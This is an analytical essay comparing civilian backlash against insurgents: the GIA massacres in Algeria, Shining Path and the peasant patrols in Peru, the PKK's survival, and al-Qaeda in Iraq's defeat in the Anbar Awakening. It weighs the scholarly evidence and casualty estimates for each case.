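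These militias were the largest mobilization of opponents in the war, but people did not always join them because they disapproved of the GIA. *Representation, civil war and humanitarian intervention* (Mundy 2010) quotes an Algerian who told the French newspaper Libération in 1997 that the conflict had become a tribal war in the countryside. In his account, Islamists would kill a member of a tribe with ties to the state. The tribe would get weapons from the security services and attack families with sons among the rebels, and the rebels would return to massacre the tribe. He blamed the army for drawing in people who had never wanted to take sides.

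Militiamen were also accused of abducting, torturing and executing civilians. In April 1998 the authorities arrested two mayors in the western province of Relizane over such allegations against their militias, but released both within days and did not pursue the case. Villagers near such a militia might have feared it as much as the GIA.

### The massacres of 1996–98

The killing of civilians grew much worse in late 1996. Hafez counts at least 76 massacres between November 1996 and July 2001, 42 of them in 1997. Most took place in the GIA's areas of operation, in villages around Algiers, Blida, Medea, Ain Defla and Relizane. Ashour puts the number at more than 300 for 1997 alone. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. The research he draws on counted any attack that killed more than five civilians, whereas other lists include only massacres that the press reported widely.

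In the worst massacres, the attackers stayed for hours. At Raïs, south of Algiers, they killed between 98 and 300 people one night in late August 1997. Less than four weeks later, attackers killed as many as 417 at Bentalha. A series of attacks in the west at the turn of the year killed 412 people, according to early reports. Most of the massacres took place in districts that had voted for the FIS, and many of the dead at Bentalha were relatives of AIS fighters.

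Kalyvas (1999), in *Wanton and Senseless?*, argued that the killing, which much of the press described as senseless, was a strategy. In the mid-1990s the rebels had dominated many villages on the plain south of Algiers, and the villagers had cooperated, willingly or not. As the army returned, neither side fully controlled these villages, and people began going over to the state, for example by asking it for weapons. The rebels punished defectors and their neighbours severely to deter others from following them. In a 1998 article for Le Monde, Kalyvas described the aim as "making betrayal very expensive".

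In Hafez's account, the GIA carried out the massacres because it was losing supporters, not the other way around. The dates largely support him. Units had been leaving since the summer of 1995, voters had defied the group that November, and former members had killed its leader in July 1996, all before the massacres that Hafez counts. Lost support was therefore partly a cause of the massacres, and the massacres cannot explain why the GIA's decline began.

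Even if defections came first, the massacres could have caused more of them. Suppose that 1,000 people defect because the army has returned, that every 100 defections provoke one massacre, and that each massacre drives another 50 people to defect. The first 1,000 defections lead to ten massacres, which cause 500 more defections, which lead to five more massacres, and so on. Eventually 2,000 people defect, half of them because of the massacres. If each massacre drove out more than 100 people, every round would be larger than the last until the group had nobody left to lose. But if each massacre frightened 50 would-be defectors into staying, only about 670 people would leave, and the massacres would have reduced defections as intended.

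Massacres could deter people from siding with the state only if those who did not were safe, and often they were not. The villagers of Raïs had formed no militia because they trusted the nearby barracks to protect them. A French radio correspondent in Oran reported that victims in the west had refused weapons. By early September 1997, people around Algiers were arming and barricading themselves. At Sidi Hamed, where attackers killed about 100 people in January 1998, survivors said they had been asking for weapons for three months. These reports, which Mundy collects, suggest that the massacres pushed more people towards the state than they frightened into staying with the rebels. But villagers who quietly went on obeying the rebels would have been less likely to tell a journalist.

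Kalyvas calls the massacres mostly selective, while Hafez calls them indiscriminate. The attackers often seem to have targeted particular families or neighbourhoods. But Kalyvas's 2006 book defines violence as indiscriminate when attackers choose victims by group or place, which would include killing a defector's children, who had not defected themselves. A man considering joining a militia might have kept his family safe by staying out of it, but his family had no say in the decision.

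### The ceasefire of 1997 and the end of the group

The massacres helped drive the AIS out of the war. It had already opened talks with army officers, and a general from military intelligence had visited its mountain headquarters. Its ceasefire took effect on 1 October 1997, just over a week after the Bentalha massacre, although the government had made no substantial concessions. Ashour collected the commanders' explanations. Madani Mezraq, the AIS leader, said that the "jihad was just about to be buried by its own sons". His commander in the east said that the perpetrators of the massacres had been using the AIS as cover. Many people saw all armed Islamists as one movement, so the AIS was losing public goodwill over killings it had condemned. It also could not protect its fighters' families. One commander sent men to Bentalha when he heard about the attack, but said they were too late.

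The AIS had other reasons to stop fighting. Talks between the government and FIS politicians had failed three times, and the AIS was fighting both the army and the GIA. But in its statement at the time, the AIS also cited the massacres, saying that the ceasefire would expose whoever was behind them. After the ceasefire, the AIS worked with the state against the GIA, helping to clear it from the Jijel mountains in the east. Some reporters interpreted the massacres in the west that winter as revenge on communities loyal to the AIS, which would mean that a defection had again led to a massacre.

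In 1998 another faction, under Hassan Hattab, left the GIA and became the Salafist Group for Preaching and Combat (GSPC). Even committed jihadists came to regard the GIA as a failure. One of its former commanders, later a senior religious official in al-Qaeda's North African branch, blamed GIA members' poor grasp of Islamic law, their extreme doctrines, and mistrust that made the group's factions want to eliminate one another.

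Some smaller GIA factions followed the AIS into an amnesty by 2000. The rest fought on under Antar Zouabri, who had succeeded Zitouni in 1996 and led the group until 2002. Hafez says the GIA had ceased to exist by 2004, while Ashour dates the destruction of its last remnants to 2005.

### Who carried out the massacres?

Many Algerians doubted that the GIA was responsible for all the massacres, and their question, "Who is killing?", became the name of a long public debate. Survivors wanted to know why soldiers in nearby barracks had done nothing. One man from Bentalha said troops and tanks stood at the edge of the neighbourhood while the killing continued. Amnesty International reported cases in which the security forces had stopped people from fleeing a massacre. An Algerian conscript seeking asylum in London said he had stood guard outside a village while a special unit went in, and that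 its men came back wearing false beards and bloodstained clothes. A man who presented himself as a serving intelligence officer told Le Monde that the security services had infiltrated the GIA and carried out some massacres themselves. He attributed the Raïs and Bentalha massacres to infiltrated GIA units that the services had lost control of.

Other evidence points to the GIA. Survivors at Raïs recognised a local rebel leader among the attackers, and the group claimed responsibility for the killings at Ktiten. Officials said that the rebels had laid mines to keep troops out of some villages, and that tanks would have killed more civilians. The men who accused the army were mostly anonymous, and several were seeking asylum, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. When Mundy wrote in 2010, nobody had held a formal inquiry into the massacres.

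Kalyvas held the Islamist rebels responsible for most of the massacres and claimed that survivors, foreign governments and experts broadly agreed. Mundy checked Kalyvas's sources, many of them newspaper articles, and found much less agreement. Witnesses at Béni Messous, near Algiers, had told reporters that most of the attackers wore national police jackets. In January 1998 a US State Department spokesman said it was sometimes unclear who the perpetrators were. The reporting was probably also biased. Censors worked inside Algeria's printing plants, and armed government minders accompanied foreign reporters to the massacre sites, so it was safer for a witness to accuse the rebels than the army.

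Some of Mundy's corrections weaken Kalyvas's argument. To show how the rebels deterred defection, Kalyvas quoted a fighter who told a young villager that if he took the state's weapons, the first bullet would be for him. In the original article, the villager jokingly makes this threat to the fighter, although the fighter then puts a gun to his head and jokes back. Kalyvas also cited a survivor as having recognised her former teacher among the killers, but she had only described seeing him at a fake checkpoint.

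Kalyvas linked the massacres to army offensives that were loosening the rebels' hold on the area. But one of his examples, an offensive near Bentalha, began three days after the massacre there, and Mundy found the same order in Kalyvas's two other examples. In these cases the army seems to have been responding to the killing.

Mundy also thinks that Kalyvas generalised from too few cases. Kalyvas concentrated on the months from July to October 1997 and returned repeatedly to Raïs and Bentalha, which account for between 6 and 14 percent of the deaths in his own data. He said little about the massacres in the remote west, where local politics may have been quite different. Mundy offers no alternative theory and states in *“Wanton and Senseless” Revisited* (2013) that he is not trying to promote one. He objects to the assumption that all the massacres had a single logic, because land disputes,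 private feuds and state operations may have played a part in some of them.

These criticisms weaken Kalyvas's account of particular massacres more than his claim that defection came first. The evidence for the splits of 1995 and 1996 comes mainly from the rebels' own statements and from interviews with their commanders. Hafez does not independently confirm Kalyvas's account of the massacres, since he cites Kalyvas for the claim that they were a response to defections. Mundy also criticises Hafez's earlier work for assuming that the GIA was guilty.

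If soldiers or their agents carried out some of the massacres, part of the reaction in late 1997 was not backlash, because people were blaming the GIA for violence that someone else had committed. This doubt affects the AIS ceasefire most. Ashour argues that the massacres pushed the AIS to stop fighting regardless of who was behind them. The splits of 1995 and 1996 are much safer evidence of backlash, because the men who left were reacting to their own leaders' orders and statements. That would be true even if the security services had infiltrated the leadership.

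### Other reasons for the GIA's defeat

The state was recovering well before the massacres reached their peak. With French help, Algeria renegotiated its debts with the International Monetary Fund and obtained a loan that helped pay for the war. Military spending rose from 1.7 percent of national income in the mid-1980s to 4.6 percent. By 1995 the government had 60,000 soldiers, gendarmes and police in a specialised anti-guerrilla force, while all the rebel groups together had between 10,000 and 28,000 fighters. France also supplied intelligence and cracked down on GIA networks on its own soil. A state with these resources might have defeated the GIA even if the group had spared civilians.

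The AIS provides a rough comparison, because it faced the same state but mostly limited its attacks to the security forces and officials. Ashour reports that it gained ground from the GIA in 1996 and 1997, and that its roughly 7,000 fighters followed Mezraq into the ceasefire without a split. Pressure from a stronger state is therefore not enough to explain why the GIA collapsed. But the army had more reason to concentrate on the GIA, which was the greater threat in 1994 and 1995 and fought around the capital, in the most heavily garrisoned region of the country. Ashour also attributes much of the difference to leadership, since Mezraq could control his men and the GIA never had a leader who could do the same. The AIS's restraint did not bring it victory either, and it disbanded without winning back the FIS's right to take part in politics.

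The state's recovery also made backlash easier, because the state could supply the rifles that villagers needed if they wanted to fight the GIA. Some of the French help may have been a reaction to the GIA, which had made France one of its targets.

The loss of leaders explains less of the GIA's decline. The state had killed or captured three national leaders by 1995, and the group fought on for years afterwards. But these losses may have made it more violent. Former members blamed its course partly on younger leaders with little religious training, and rapid turnover would have helped such men to rise. Zitouni's death in 1996 was part of the backlash, because men who had left the GIA killed him.

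The amnesty came too late to have caused the group's break-up, which was well under way by 1996. According to figures from January 2000, about 800 GIA members surrendered, compared with 4,200 from the AIS. The amnesty probably hastened the end of the GIA, which was already shrinking, by giving fighters a safer way to leave.

### How many fighters did it lose?

Estimates of the GIA's size seem to contradict this account. Hafez gives these ranges:

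| Group | 1994–95 | 1998–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| GIA | 2,000–5,000 | 5,000–6,800 |
| AIS | 4,000–8,000 | 4,800–6,000 |

The later figures mostly count people who had left the GIA, which makes the group look at least as large after the purges, splits and massacres as before them. The lower figure is an estimate of GSPC fighters from a 2008 report by the American broadcaster NPR. Hafez includes these fighters because they had belonged to the GIA before the split of 1998. For the higher figure, he combined the top of NPR's range with the 800 or so GIA members who surrendered in 2000.

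The table therefore gives no evidence that the GIA kept its strength, but it cannot show how much the group shrank. It is doubtful even as a count of people who left, because some GSPC fighters may have joined after 1998 without ever belonging to the GIA. The same problem weakens Hafez's claim that the GIA and the AIS were roughly equal in strength, which he uses to argue against the theory that stronger rebels attack weaker ones.

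If the NPR estimate is even roughly right, the GIA's collapse took far fewer rebels out of the war than one might expect. Some surrendered and others died, but many may have kept fighting under Hattab in the GSPC, which continued the war against the Algerian state and became al-Qaeda's North African branch in 2007.

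## Peru: Shining Path and the peasant patrols

Shining Path, a Maoist party in Peru, expected peasants to be the main force of its revolution, but it killed thousands of them, and many others took up arms against it. As in Algeria, the state eventually armed villagers against the rebels. It is much clearer in Peru than in Algeria who did the killing, because a truth commission later collected thousands of reports of deaths. It is harder to say what defeated the party, because it had already lost much of the countryside when the police captured its leader, Abimael Guzmán, in September 1992.

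### How the party came to kill peasants

Shining Path had 51 militants when it was founded in 1970 and 520 militants and close sympathisers by 1980, according to *Informe Final de la CVR (Fascículo 2)* (2008), a summary of the truth commission's findings. Its organisers were often teachers and university students, and its base was Ayacucho, a poor department in the Andes. On 17 May 1980, the day before Peru's first election after 12 years of military rule, the party began its war by burning election materials in the town of Chuschi.

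*Beyond Counterinsurgency* (Fumerton, 2018), based on fieldwork in Ayacucho, reports that Shining Path won considerable sympathy in its first two years. The group gave land to poor peasants and kept order. But attacks were driving the police from their rural posts, so some of this apparent sympathy may have been obedience to the only authority left.

Shining Path's relations with the peasants broke down from the second half of 1982, when the party set out to remove every trace of the state from the countryside. It killed officials and community leaders and replaced them with its own commissars. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Final Report* blames an ideology that "sees classes, not individuals". The party treated peasants with closer ties to the market as class enemies. It also tried to provoke the army into overreacting, regardless of the harm to peasants.

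Shining Path's local leadership also got worse. In the district of Vinchos, the party sent its trained organisers to other regions and replaced them with local youths, who used their new power in family quarrels.

### The Lucanamarca massacre

Lucanamarca is a district of sheep and cattle ranchers. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Exhumations in Lucanamarca*, Shining Path appointed young locals to run the district in 1982 and won some people over by sharing out confiscated goods. It also banned free trade and travel to the coast, where the ranchers sold their cattle. One of its local leaders, Olegario Curitomay, kept selling cattle himself. In February 1983 he ordered the murder of Marciano Huancahuari, a wealthy relative with whom he had a legal dispute over family property. Locals say Huancahuari had paid the party to leave him alone but refused to give up his land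 and animals.

Two neighbouring towns rebelled that month. In Sacsamarca, residents killed two of the party's leaders. The party took 30 people prisoner and was about to execute them when police arrived by helicopter and freed them, but the police also killed six innocent people. Sacsamarca's new authorities asked for weapons but did not get them. In Huancasancos, a crowd armed with sticks and stones killed the party's commander for the area.

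Lucanamarca's own authorities formed a defence committee. On 27 March they caught Curitomay, and he was beaten, shot and burned in the town square. Expecting revenge, the authorities sent a delegation to ask for soldiers, who arrived at noon on 4 April, the day after the attack.

On 3 April a force of 80 to 100 people, including peasants whom the party had taken from other places, came down through the district from the highlands. At about six in the morning they killed 29 people at Yanaccollpa with hatchets and machetes, including children and old people. They killed 11 more at two other ranches, and then a group of villagers who had gone to see what was happening. In the late afternoon they reached the town and killed 18 people. They were preparing to kill the women and children in the square when a young man shouted that the police were close, and the attackers left. The commission counted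 69 dead.

The attackers shouted "Death to informers and traitors", but they chose most of their victims by village, which made the violence indiscriminate by Kalyvas's definition. They let a man from Huancasancos go after he argued that he had nothing to do with Lucanamarca, and they spared two of Curitomay's relatives. An infant was among the dead. Guzmán later said that the central leadership had planned the attack in response to the army and the peasants fighting on its side.

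Lucanamarca had rebelled before the massacre, so earlier killings, confiscations and the trade ban must have caused the revolt. The massacre did not restore the party's control of the province, where residents and police fought off later attacks. It may have been more effective at intimidating people elsewhere. Most peasants in Ayacucho were still trying to stay out of the war, and *Comités de Autodefensa (CAD)*, the commission's chapter on the patrols, says that fear of the party paralysed them for several years. Siding with the state was also dangerous, as the police who later set up a base in Lucanamarca robbed, raped and killed its people.

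### Who killed whom

Shining Path was responsible for 54 percent of the deaths that people reported to the commission. Many deaths went unreported, so the commission also estimated the full toll from the overlap between lists of victims. For example, if one list has 600 names, another has 400, and 200 names are on both, then the second list includes a third of the people on the first. If it also includes a third of all the dead, there were 1,200 of them. This method works only if being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other.

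In Peru, human rights groups had recorded mostly killings by the state. One of their lists had 2,933 killings by the state and only 78 by Shining Path. Shining Path's victims appeared almost entirely on the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's list. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) added a government list with 12,442 killings by Shining Path and used a model that allows for such differences between lists.

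| | Commission, 2003 | Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated deaths | 69,280 | 58,234 |
| Share killed by Shining Path | 46% | 58% |
| Share killed by the state | 30% | 38% |
| Share killed by others | 24% | 4% |

With less restrictive assumptions, the 2019 estimate rises to about 66,000. Nearly all the increase is in killings by the state, and the probability that Shining Path killed more people than the state falls from almost 100 percent to about 90 percent. Even so, Peru was unusual, because in Guatemala, El Salvador and Argentina state forces committed 20 or 30 times as much violence as the guerrillas. Peruvian peasants had good reason to fear both sides, but the state was a more plausible protector than in those countries, especially once the army became more selective.

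### How the patrols formed and what they did

Peruvians call the patrols *rondas campesinas*. The first ones began as local revolts. In January 1983 villagers in the highlands of Huanta killed 12 rebels after Shining Path murdered their community leaders. The armed forces, which had just taken over the war in Ayacucho, then moved peasants into guarded settlements and ordered them to organise. Fumerton considers the armed forces the main reason the patrols spread between 1983 and 1985. Patrols also forced neighbouring villages to join, sometimes by killing people, and some used their power to loot their neighbours. The number of patrols is therefore a poor measure of how many peasants had turned against Shining Path.

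In other places the peasants were more willing. Farmers in the Apurímac valley grew coffee, cocoa and coca for sale, but the party wanted them to live by subsistence farming. In 1984 the farmers formed a militia that eventually covered the whole valley. Drug traffickers paid it dues, which it used to buy weapons and hire full-time fighters.

A Shining Path member, apparently a teacher, wrote in a notebook in 1985 that the patrols had made the roads difficult for strangers and wiped out dozens of the party's village committees. The writer claimed that 90 percent of the party's fighters had deserted or fallen into enemy hands, and that some platoons had handed over their leaders and joined the patrols. The figure cannot be true of the whole party, which was expanding into other regions at the time, but a member had little reason to exaggerate the patrols' success. Supporters who left the party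 often became its opponents.

Hostile villages also stopped supplying food. A militia commander in the district of Tambo told Fumerton that the first rebels to surrender there were exhausted, ill and malnourished.

These gains did not last everywhere. President Alan García, who took office in 1985, promised to prosecute soldiers for abuses, and most army units in Ayacucho stopped patrolling. The party was again the strongest force nearby, so many villages disbanded their militias and accommodated it, though they had probably not forgiven it. This fits Kalyvas's argument about control.

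In 1988 the party began a new offensive and put more pressure on villages. That April, 40 heavily armed fighters and hundreds of peasants attacked the Apurímac militia's main base and lost. The militia regained the valley within two years and sent men into the highlands to organise others. By the end of 1989 nearly all of northern Ayacucho had patrols, but the provinces further south held back from forming them until the army put pressure on them in the 1990s.

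The best evidence that peasants turned on Shining Path without waiting for the state comes from the Tulumayo valley, in the department of Junín. The police left in 1987, and for two years people put up with the party's rule while they could still sell their potatoes. In late 1989 the party closed the road to the market, and hunger spread. It murdered the first villagers who met to organise against it, but others took their place and, in January 1990, asked the army for help. The army refused because it did not trust them. They fought anyway, using the training the party had given them. In March they ambushed and killed nine rebels and carried the heads to the barracks to prove which side they were on. Within three months all 48 communities had patrols, some formed under threat from the army and other patrols, and the party left for good.

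The peasants revolted against hunger as much as against killing. Shining Path might have kept the valley longer if it had killed just as many people but left the road open.

### From repression to shotguns

In 1983 and 1984 the army treated whole communities as the enemy, and the two sides together killed an estimated 19,468 people, 28 percent of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's total for the war. The commission concluded that the army's repression delayed the break between Shining Path and the poorer peasants. In August 1989 the army adopted a new strategy, which distinguished friendly, neutral and hostile populations and tried to win people over.

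The general in charge of Ayacucho warned in 1989 that arming the patrols would create a parallel army. García nevertheless went to the Apurímac valley and handed over about a hundred shotguns himself. In November 1991 his successor, Alberto Fujimori, gave the patrols legal recognition and allowed them to have guns. State forces killed fewer people between 1989 and 1993 than before, although death squads appeared and forced disappearances continued.

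Peasants therefore had less to fear from the army just when they had more reason to fight the party. This makes it hard to say how much of the patrols' growth was backlash. In Tulumayo, at least, people rebelled against the party before the army was willing to help them.

### What the party had lost before Guzmán's capture

According to *Comités de Autodefensa (CAD)*, Shining Path had lost the main areas it held in Ayacucho, Junín and three other departments by the early 1990s. It had lost the Apurímac and Tulumayo valleys by about 1990, and the war in the central jungle turned against it in 1991. Guzmán's capture cannot explain these losses because it came later, in September 1992.

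*Reconstruction and development in the twilight of civil war* places the height of Shining Path's power in 1990, when it was setting off car bombs in Lima and its victory seemed possible because the economy was in crisis. In parts of the central jungle, it held Asháninka people captive and forced them to work, so it hardly depended on willing support there. Soldiers and patrols freed many of these communities only between 1992 and 1994.

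Police intelligence officers caught Guzmán in Lima on 12 September 1992. He soon asked the government for a peace agreement and praised Fujimori. A repentance law offered immunity to members who surrendered and informed on others, and violence fell sharply. The stronghold of Sello de Oro fell in October 1993. Some members fought on, and a field commander known as Artemio remained free until 2012, according to *Peru's Shining Path in Decline as Its MOVADEF Political Arm Broadens Appeal*.

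*The Shining Path*, a book chapter on attacks against the group's leaders, argues instead that the party withstood the capture. In this account, the party still had a lot of communal support and an organised bureaucracy in 1992, and it became more vulnerable to the loss of leaders only later, as it lost both. But surviving in some form is a low standard for a party that had recently hoped to take over the country. The claim about support is also hard to reconcile with the patrols' victories, unless most of the remaining support was in other regions.

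The patrols had beaten the party in much of the countryside before Guzmán's capture in September 1992, and the capture probably explains why the rest of the party collapsed so quickly. The two also reinforced each other. Fumerton writes that the capture destroyed the party's image of invincibility and encouraged everyone fighting it, so some people who joined the patrols afterwards may simply have been joining the winning side.

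### Why did the PKK survive its leader's capture?

The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which began a guerrilla war against Turkey in 1984, also lost its leader when Turkey captured Abdullah Öcalan in 1999, but it carried on. Kınay Kılıç (2026), in *The Impact of Popular Support on Terrorist Group Survival*, compares it with Shining Path because the two started out alike. Both were centralised groups that followed Mao's theory of guerrilla war, had a base in poor rural areas, used violence against civilians and faced village militias.

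Kınay Kılıç argues that the PKK withstood the loss of its leader better than Shining Path did because it had popular support. Supporters provided recruits, kept silent about the group and helped it adapt. The PKK had conscripted Kurds by force but stopped in the mid-1990s because this was alienating them. It also benefited from legal pro-Kurdish parties. After Öcalan's capture, it gave up its demand for a separate state and loosened its command structure. Shining Path kept coercing peasants and had little support left to rebuild from when Guzmán was captured.

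There is little evidence on support for the years that matter most. Kınay Kılıç cites surveys showing that Kurds' views of the PKK improved between 2011 and 2013, more than a decade after the capture. For Peru, the paper relies partly on polls about García and Fujimori, which are weak evidence of what peasants in Ayacucho thought. Kınay Kılıç also attributes all of the roughly 70,000 deaths in the war to Shining Path, which exaggerates the contrast.

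Observers in 1999 were less impressed by the PKK's support. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Capture of Abdullah Ocalan and the Future of Counter Terrorism* (1999) reported that Turkish intelligence had improved dramatically, which suggested that people were dissatisfied with the group. It dated the PKK's losses from October 1998, when Syria stopped supporting it. That September, the institute's *Is the PKK in Turkey on the Ropes?* (1999) compared the PKK's decline to Shining Path's. If these reports were right, the PKK survived while losing support.

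Foreign sanctuary could also explain why the PKK outlasted Shining Path. After its leader's capture, the PKK declared a ceasefire and withdrew its fighters to northern Iraq, while Shining Path had no such refuge. Kınay Kılıç replies that Turkish operations in Iraq and Syria did not destroy the PKK, but that could equally mean that the sanctuary worked. She concedes that she cannot rule out a role for external support. A comparison of only two groups can hardly separate the effect of sanctuary from that of popular support, since both would lead to the same outcome.

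Turkey forcibly evacuated Kurdish villages, which some scholars think increased support for the PKK, while Peru's army was learning to work with peasants. The PKK could also appeal to the national identity of Kurds, whom the Turkish state had antagonised, whereas Shining Path talked about class and banned indigenous traditions.

The PKK also did not lose its leader as completely as the comparison implies, because Öcalan went on setting its direction from prison. It returned to war several times before its leaders renounced violence in May 2025, when a commentary in The Washington Times (2025) described them as showing signs of fatigue. Kınay Kılıç, writing in 2026, still describes its armed wing as operational. Even by May 2025, the group had lasted 26 years after Öcalan's capture.

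## Iraq: al-Qaeda in Iraq, the Sunni revolt and Islamic State

Al-Qaeda in Iraq lost the support of many Sunni Arabs who had sheltered it, and from 2006 tens of thousands of them took up arms against it. Violence across Iraq then fell steeply. Unlike the farmers of Peru's Tulumayo valley, the Iraqi tribes had foreign military protection and funding, so it is hard to say how much backlash contributed to the group's defeat. The group later returned as Islamic State, and by the summer of 2014 it held a large part of the country.

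### How the group treated the people who sheltered it

The group took the name al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2004, when its leader, the Jordanian militant Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, swore loyalty to Osama bin Laden. Many of its fighters lived among the Sunni tribes of Anbar, a western province where local insurgents were already fighting the American occupation. The tribes had some reason to welcome the fighters, since both wanted the Americans out. But the group set out to rule the tribes. It punished people for smoking, pressed families to marry their daughters to its fighters and took over smuggling that had earned the tribes money. It killed sheikhs who dealt with the Americans or let their men join the police. In August 2006 it killed a sheikh near Ramadi, the provincial capital, and hid the body so that his relatives could not give him the prompt burial that Islamic custom requires.

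Much of the killing in Anbar was selective by Kalyvas's definition, because a sheikh who kept away from the Americans and the police could usually expect to live. The group's car bombs in Shia markets were indiscriminate, but their victims had never supported it. The Anbar revolt is an imperfect test of the idea that indiscriminate violence backfires, because the tribes were also reacting to targeted murders and lost income.

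Al-Qaeda's central leaders saw the danger early. In a letter dated July 2005, which the American government obtained and published that October, bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, told Zarqawi that popular support was the fighters' strongest weapon. He warned that ordinary Muslims would never accept films of fighters slaughtering hostages and, having no objection to killing captives, suggested shooting them instead. He also doubted that attacks on ordinary Shia were wise, and reminded Zarqawi that Afghans had not rallied to the Taliban in 2001 because the Taliban had shut them out of power. Al-Qaeda in Iraq called the letter a forgery, though most specialists accept it as genuine.

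On 9 November 2005 the group's suicide bombers attacked three hotels in Amman, Jordan, killing about 60 people, many of them wedding guests. Thousands of Jordanians marched against Zarqawi, and 57 members of his extended family disowned him in newspaper advertisements. He released a recording denying that he had targeted the wedding. The Pew Research Center polled Jordanians in the spring before the attacks and again the following spring.

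| Share of Jordanian Muslims who | Spring 2005 | Spring 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| had at least some confidence in bin Laden | 60% | 24% |
| thought suicide bombing of civilians often or sometimes justified | 57% | 29% |

The polls were a year apart, so the bombings may not explain the whole change. Confidence in bin Laden also fell in Pakistan, from 51 to 38 percent. But the drop in Jordan was nearly three times as large, and it is hard to think of another event there that could have caused it.

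It is less clear that this change of opinion weakened the group much, since most of the Jordanians who changed their minds had probably never given it money or shelter. The Jordanian state was a greater danger to the group. Jordanian officials said that their intelligence service helped the Americans find Zarqawi. An American air strike killed him in June 2006, but violence in Iraq kept rising for months.

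### Four failed revolts and one that spread

Sunni tribes tried to break with al-Qaeda in Iraq at least four times before the revolt that succeeded. Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, in *Testing the Surge* (2012), reconstructed these attempts from interviews with officers who had served there.

In early 2004 a large Anbar tribe, the Albu Nimr, offered the Americans men for local police units in return for money, weapons and support. The Americans assigned about a dozen special-forces soldiers to work with them. In the middle of the year al-Qaeda in Iraq began serious counterattacks and killed many tribesmen, and the alliance collapsed. In the spring of 2005 another tribe, the Albu Mahal, formed an armed group near the Syrian border, and by May it was asking for American help. American troops fought nearby but did not coordinate with it, and by September al-Qaeda in Iraq had driven the tribe out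 of the area.

Some of the survivors joined the Desert Protectors, a militia that American special forces set up that autumn. It supplied perhaps 1,000 recruits to the Iraqi army and police, but largely broke up when the Americans insisted that its members serve away from home.

The fourth attempt looked the most promising. In late 2005, 17 tribal elders formed the Anbar People's Council. Many of its members were insurgents who resented al-Qaeda in Iraq's crimes and its seizure of their smuggling income. They sent their men to join the police. In January 2006 a bomb at a recruitment drive killed 70 people. By the end of that month al-Qaeda in Iraq had killed almost half of the founding elders, and the council disbanded.

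These attempts are good evidence of backlash, because people turned on the group when hardly anyone could protect them. But they also show that a backlash can achieve little without protection. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's violence drove the tribes to revolt, and on at least three occasions the group put the revolt down with more violence.

The successful revolt, known as the Anbar Awakening, began in Ramadi in the autumn of 2006. Sheikh Sattar, from the smaller Albu Risha tribe, agreed to help an American colonel, Sean MacFarland, in exchange for protection. MacFarland was already testing ways to bring his soldiers closer to the population, while most American units still patrolled in vehicles from large bases. Over the next year the movement spread across central Iraq, and the Americans paid its members, whom they called Sons of Iraq, $300 a month each. By the end of 2007 there were 100,000 of them,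 at a total cost of about $30 million a month. Many had been insurgents themselves, so they knew where their former allies slept and where the roadside bombs were. A bomb killed Sattar in September 2007, but by then the movement could survive without him.

### Why did violence fall in 2007?

Civilian deaths in Iraq fell from more than 1,700 in May 2007 to around 500 in December, and American military deaths fell from 126 to 23. Many people credit the surge, in which President George W. Bush sent about 30,000 more soldiers and General David Petraeus moved American troops into small bases among the population. Others credit the Awakening and American payments to its fighters. A third explanation is that Sunnis and Shia had already driven each other out of mixed neighbourhoods, so neither side had targets left nearby.

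The third explanation does not fit where the violence happened. Much of it was in Anbar, where almost everyone was Sunni. In Baghdad, Shia militias that had taken over mixed neighbourhoods went on to attack the wholly Sunni ones next to them. About half of the city's main Sunni area was still unconquered when the fighting subsided.

Money alone cannot explain the change either, because the tribesmen in the failed revolts had also been promised pay. Troop numbers are not a complete explanation, since 150,000 to 155,000 American soldiers were already in Iraq when the Desert Protectors and the Anbar People's Council failed. That number had fallen before the surge added 30,000, so the total at its height was only modestly larger. What the soldiers did probably changed more than their number, especially how quickly they could reach a sheikh under attack.

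Biddle and colleagues argue that the fall in violence required both the surge and the Awakening. They used American military records of 193,264 violent incidents between 2004 and 2008 and interviews with 70 American and allied officers. For 38 areas where they knew the month the Sons of Iraq first appeared, they measured how fast violence was changing in the three months before and the three months after, as a percentage of the area's worst month. If the surge alone had been enough, violence should already have been falling quickly before the Sons of Iraq appeared.

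| Areas | Number | Trend improved afterwards | Monthly change before | Monthly change after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38 | 24 | −2.5 points | −5.8 points |
| Baghdad and Anbar | 24 | 17 | −1.9 | −7.0 |
| Violence at least half its peak | 15 | 14 | +6.9 | −10.9 |
| Violence still rising | 19 | 19 | +7.1 | −9.8 |

Violence falls by 30 points in a year at a rate of 2.5 points a month, and by 70 at a rate of 5.8. The difference mattered because the extra troops could stay for only about a year. Biddle and colleagues estimate that without the Sons of Iraq, reaching the same result could have taken more than three years of fighting at surge strength.

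Violence did not fall faster afterwards in the other 14 areas, but only three of these clearly support the view that the troops were enough. Four had far more soldiers than the Americans could have spared elsewhere. In Diyala province, the Americans used about 25,000 of their troops, almost as many as in the whole surge. Another four had seen little violence or consisted mainly of supply routes. In the last three, violence peaked soon after the Sons of Iraq appeared and then dropped sharply.

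The bottom two rows of the table are weaker evidence than they look, because violence fell almost everywhere in Iraq after the middle of 2007. Where it was still high or rising, it would probably have fallen anyway. The result for all 38 areas is less vulnerable to this problem, and it held when Biddle and colleagues varied the period from one month to twelve. But the Americans did not choose at random where to sign contracts, and they may have found it easiest to recruit Sons of Iraq where al-Qaeda in Iraq was about to lose.

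Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, analysed the same kind of military records and concluded that violence had generally peaked before the surge. They think several earlier developments contributed, but find it difficult to say which mattered most. Biddle and colleagues instead date the national decline from May 2007, and in their 38 areas violence still averaged 97 percent of its late-2006 level when the Sons of Iraq appeared. If violence did peak earlier, the case for the surge is weaker. The first revolt in Anbar could still have played an important role, but the Sons of Iraq elsewhere could not, because the great majority joined after April 2007.

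I find the argument that both were needed the most convincing of these, mainly because of the four failed revolts.

When American forces did not protect the Sunnis who turned against it, al-Qaeda in Iraq could suppress the backlash by killing them. Until the Awakening helped them, American forces had struggled for years to find the group's fighters.

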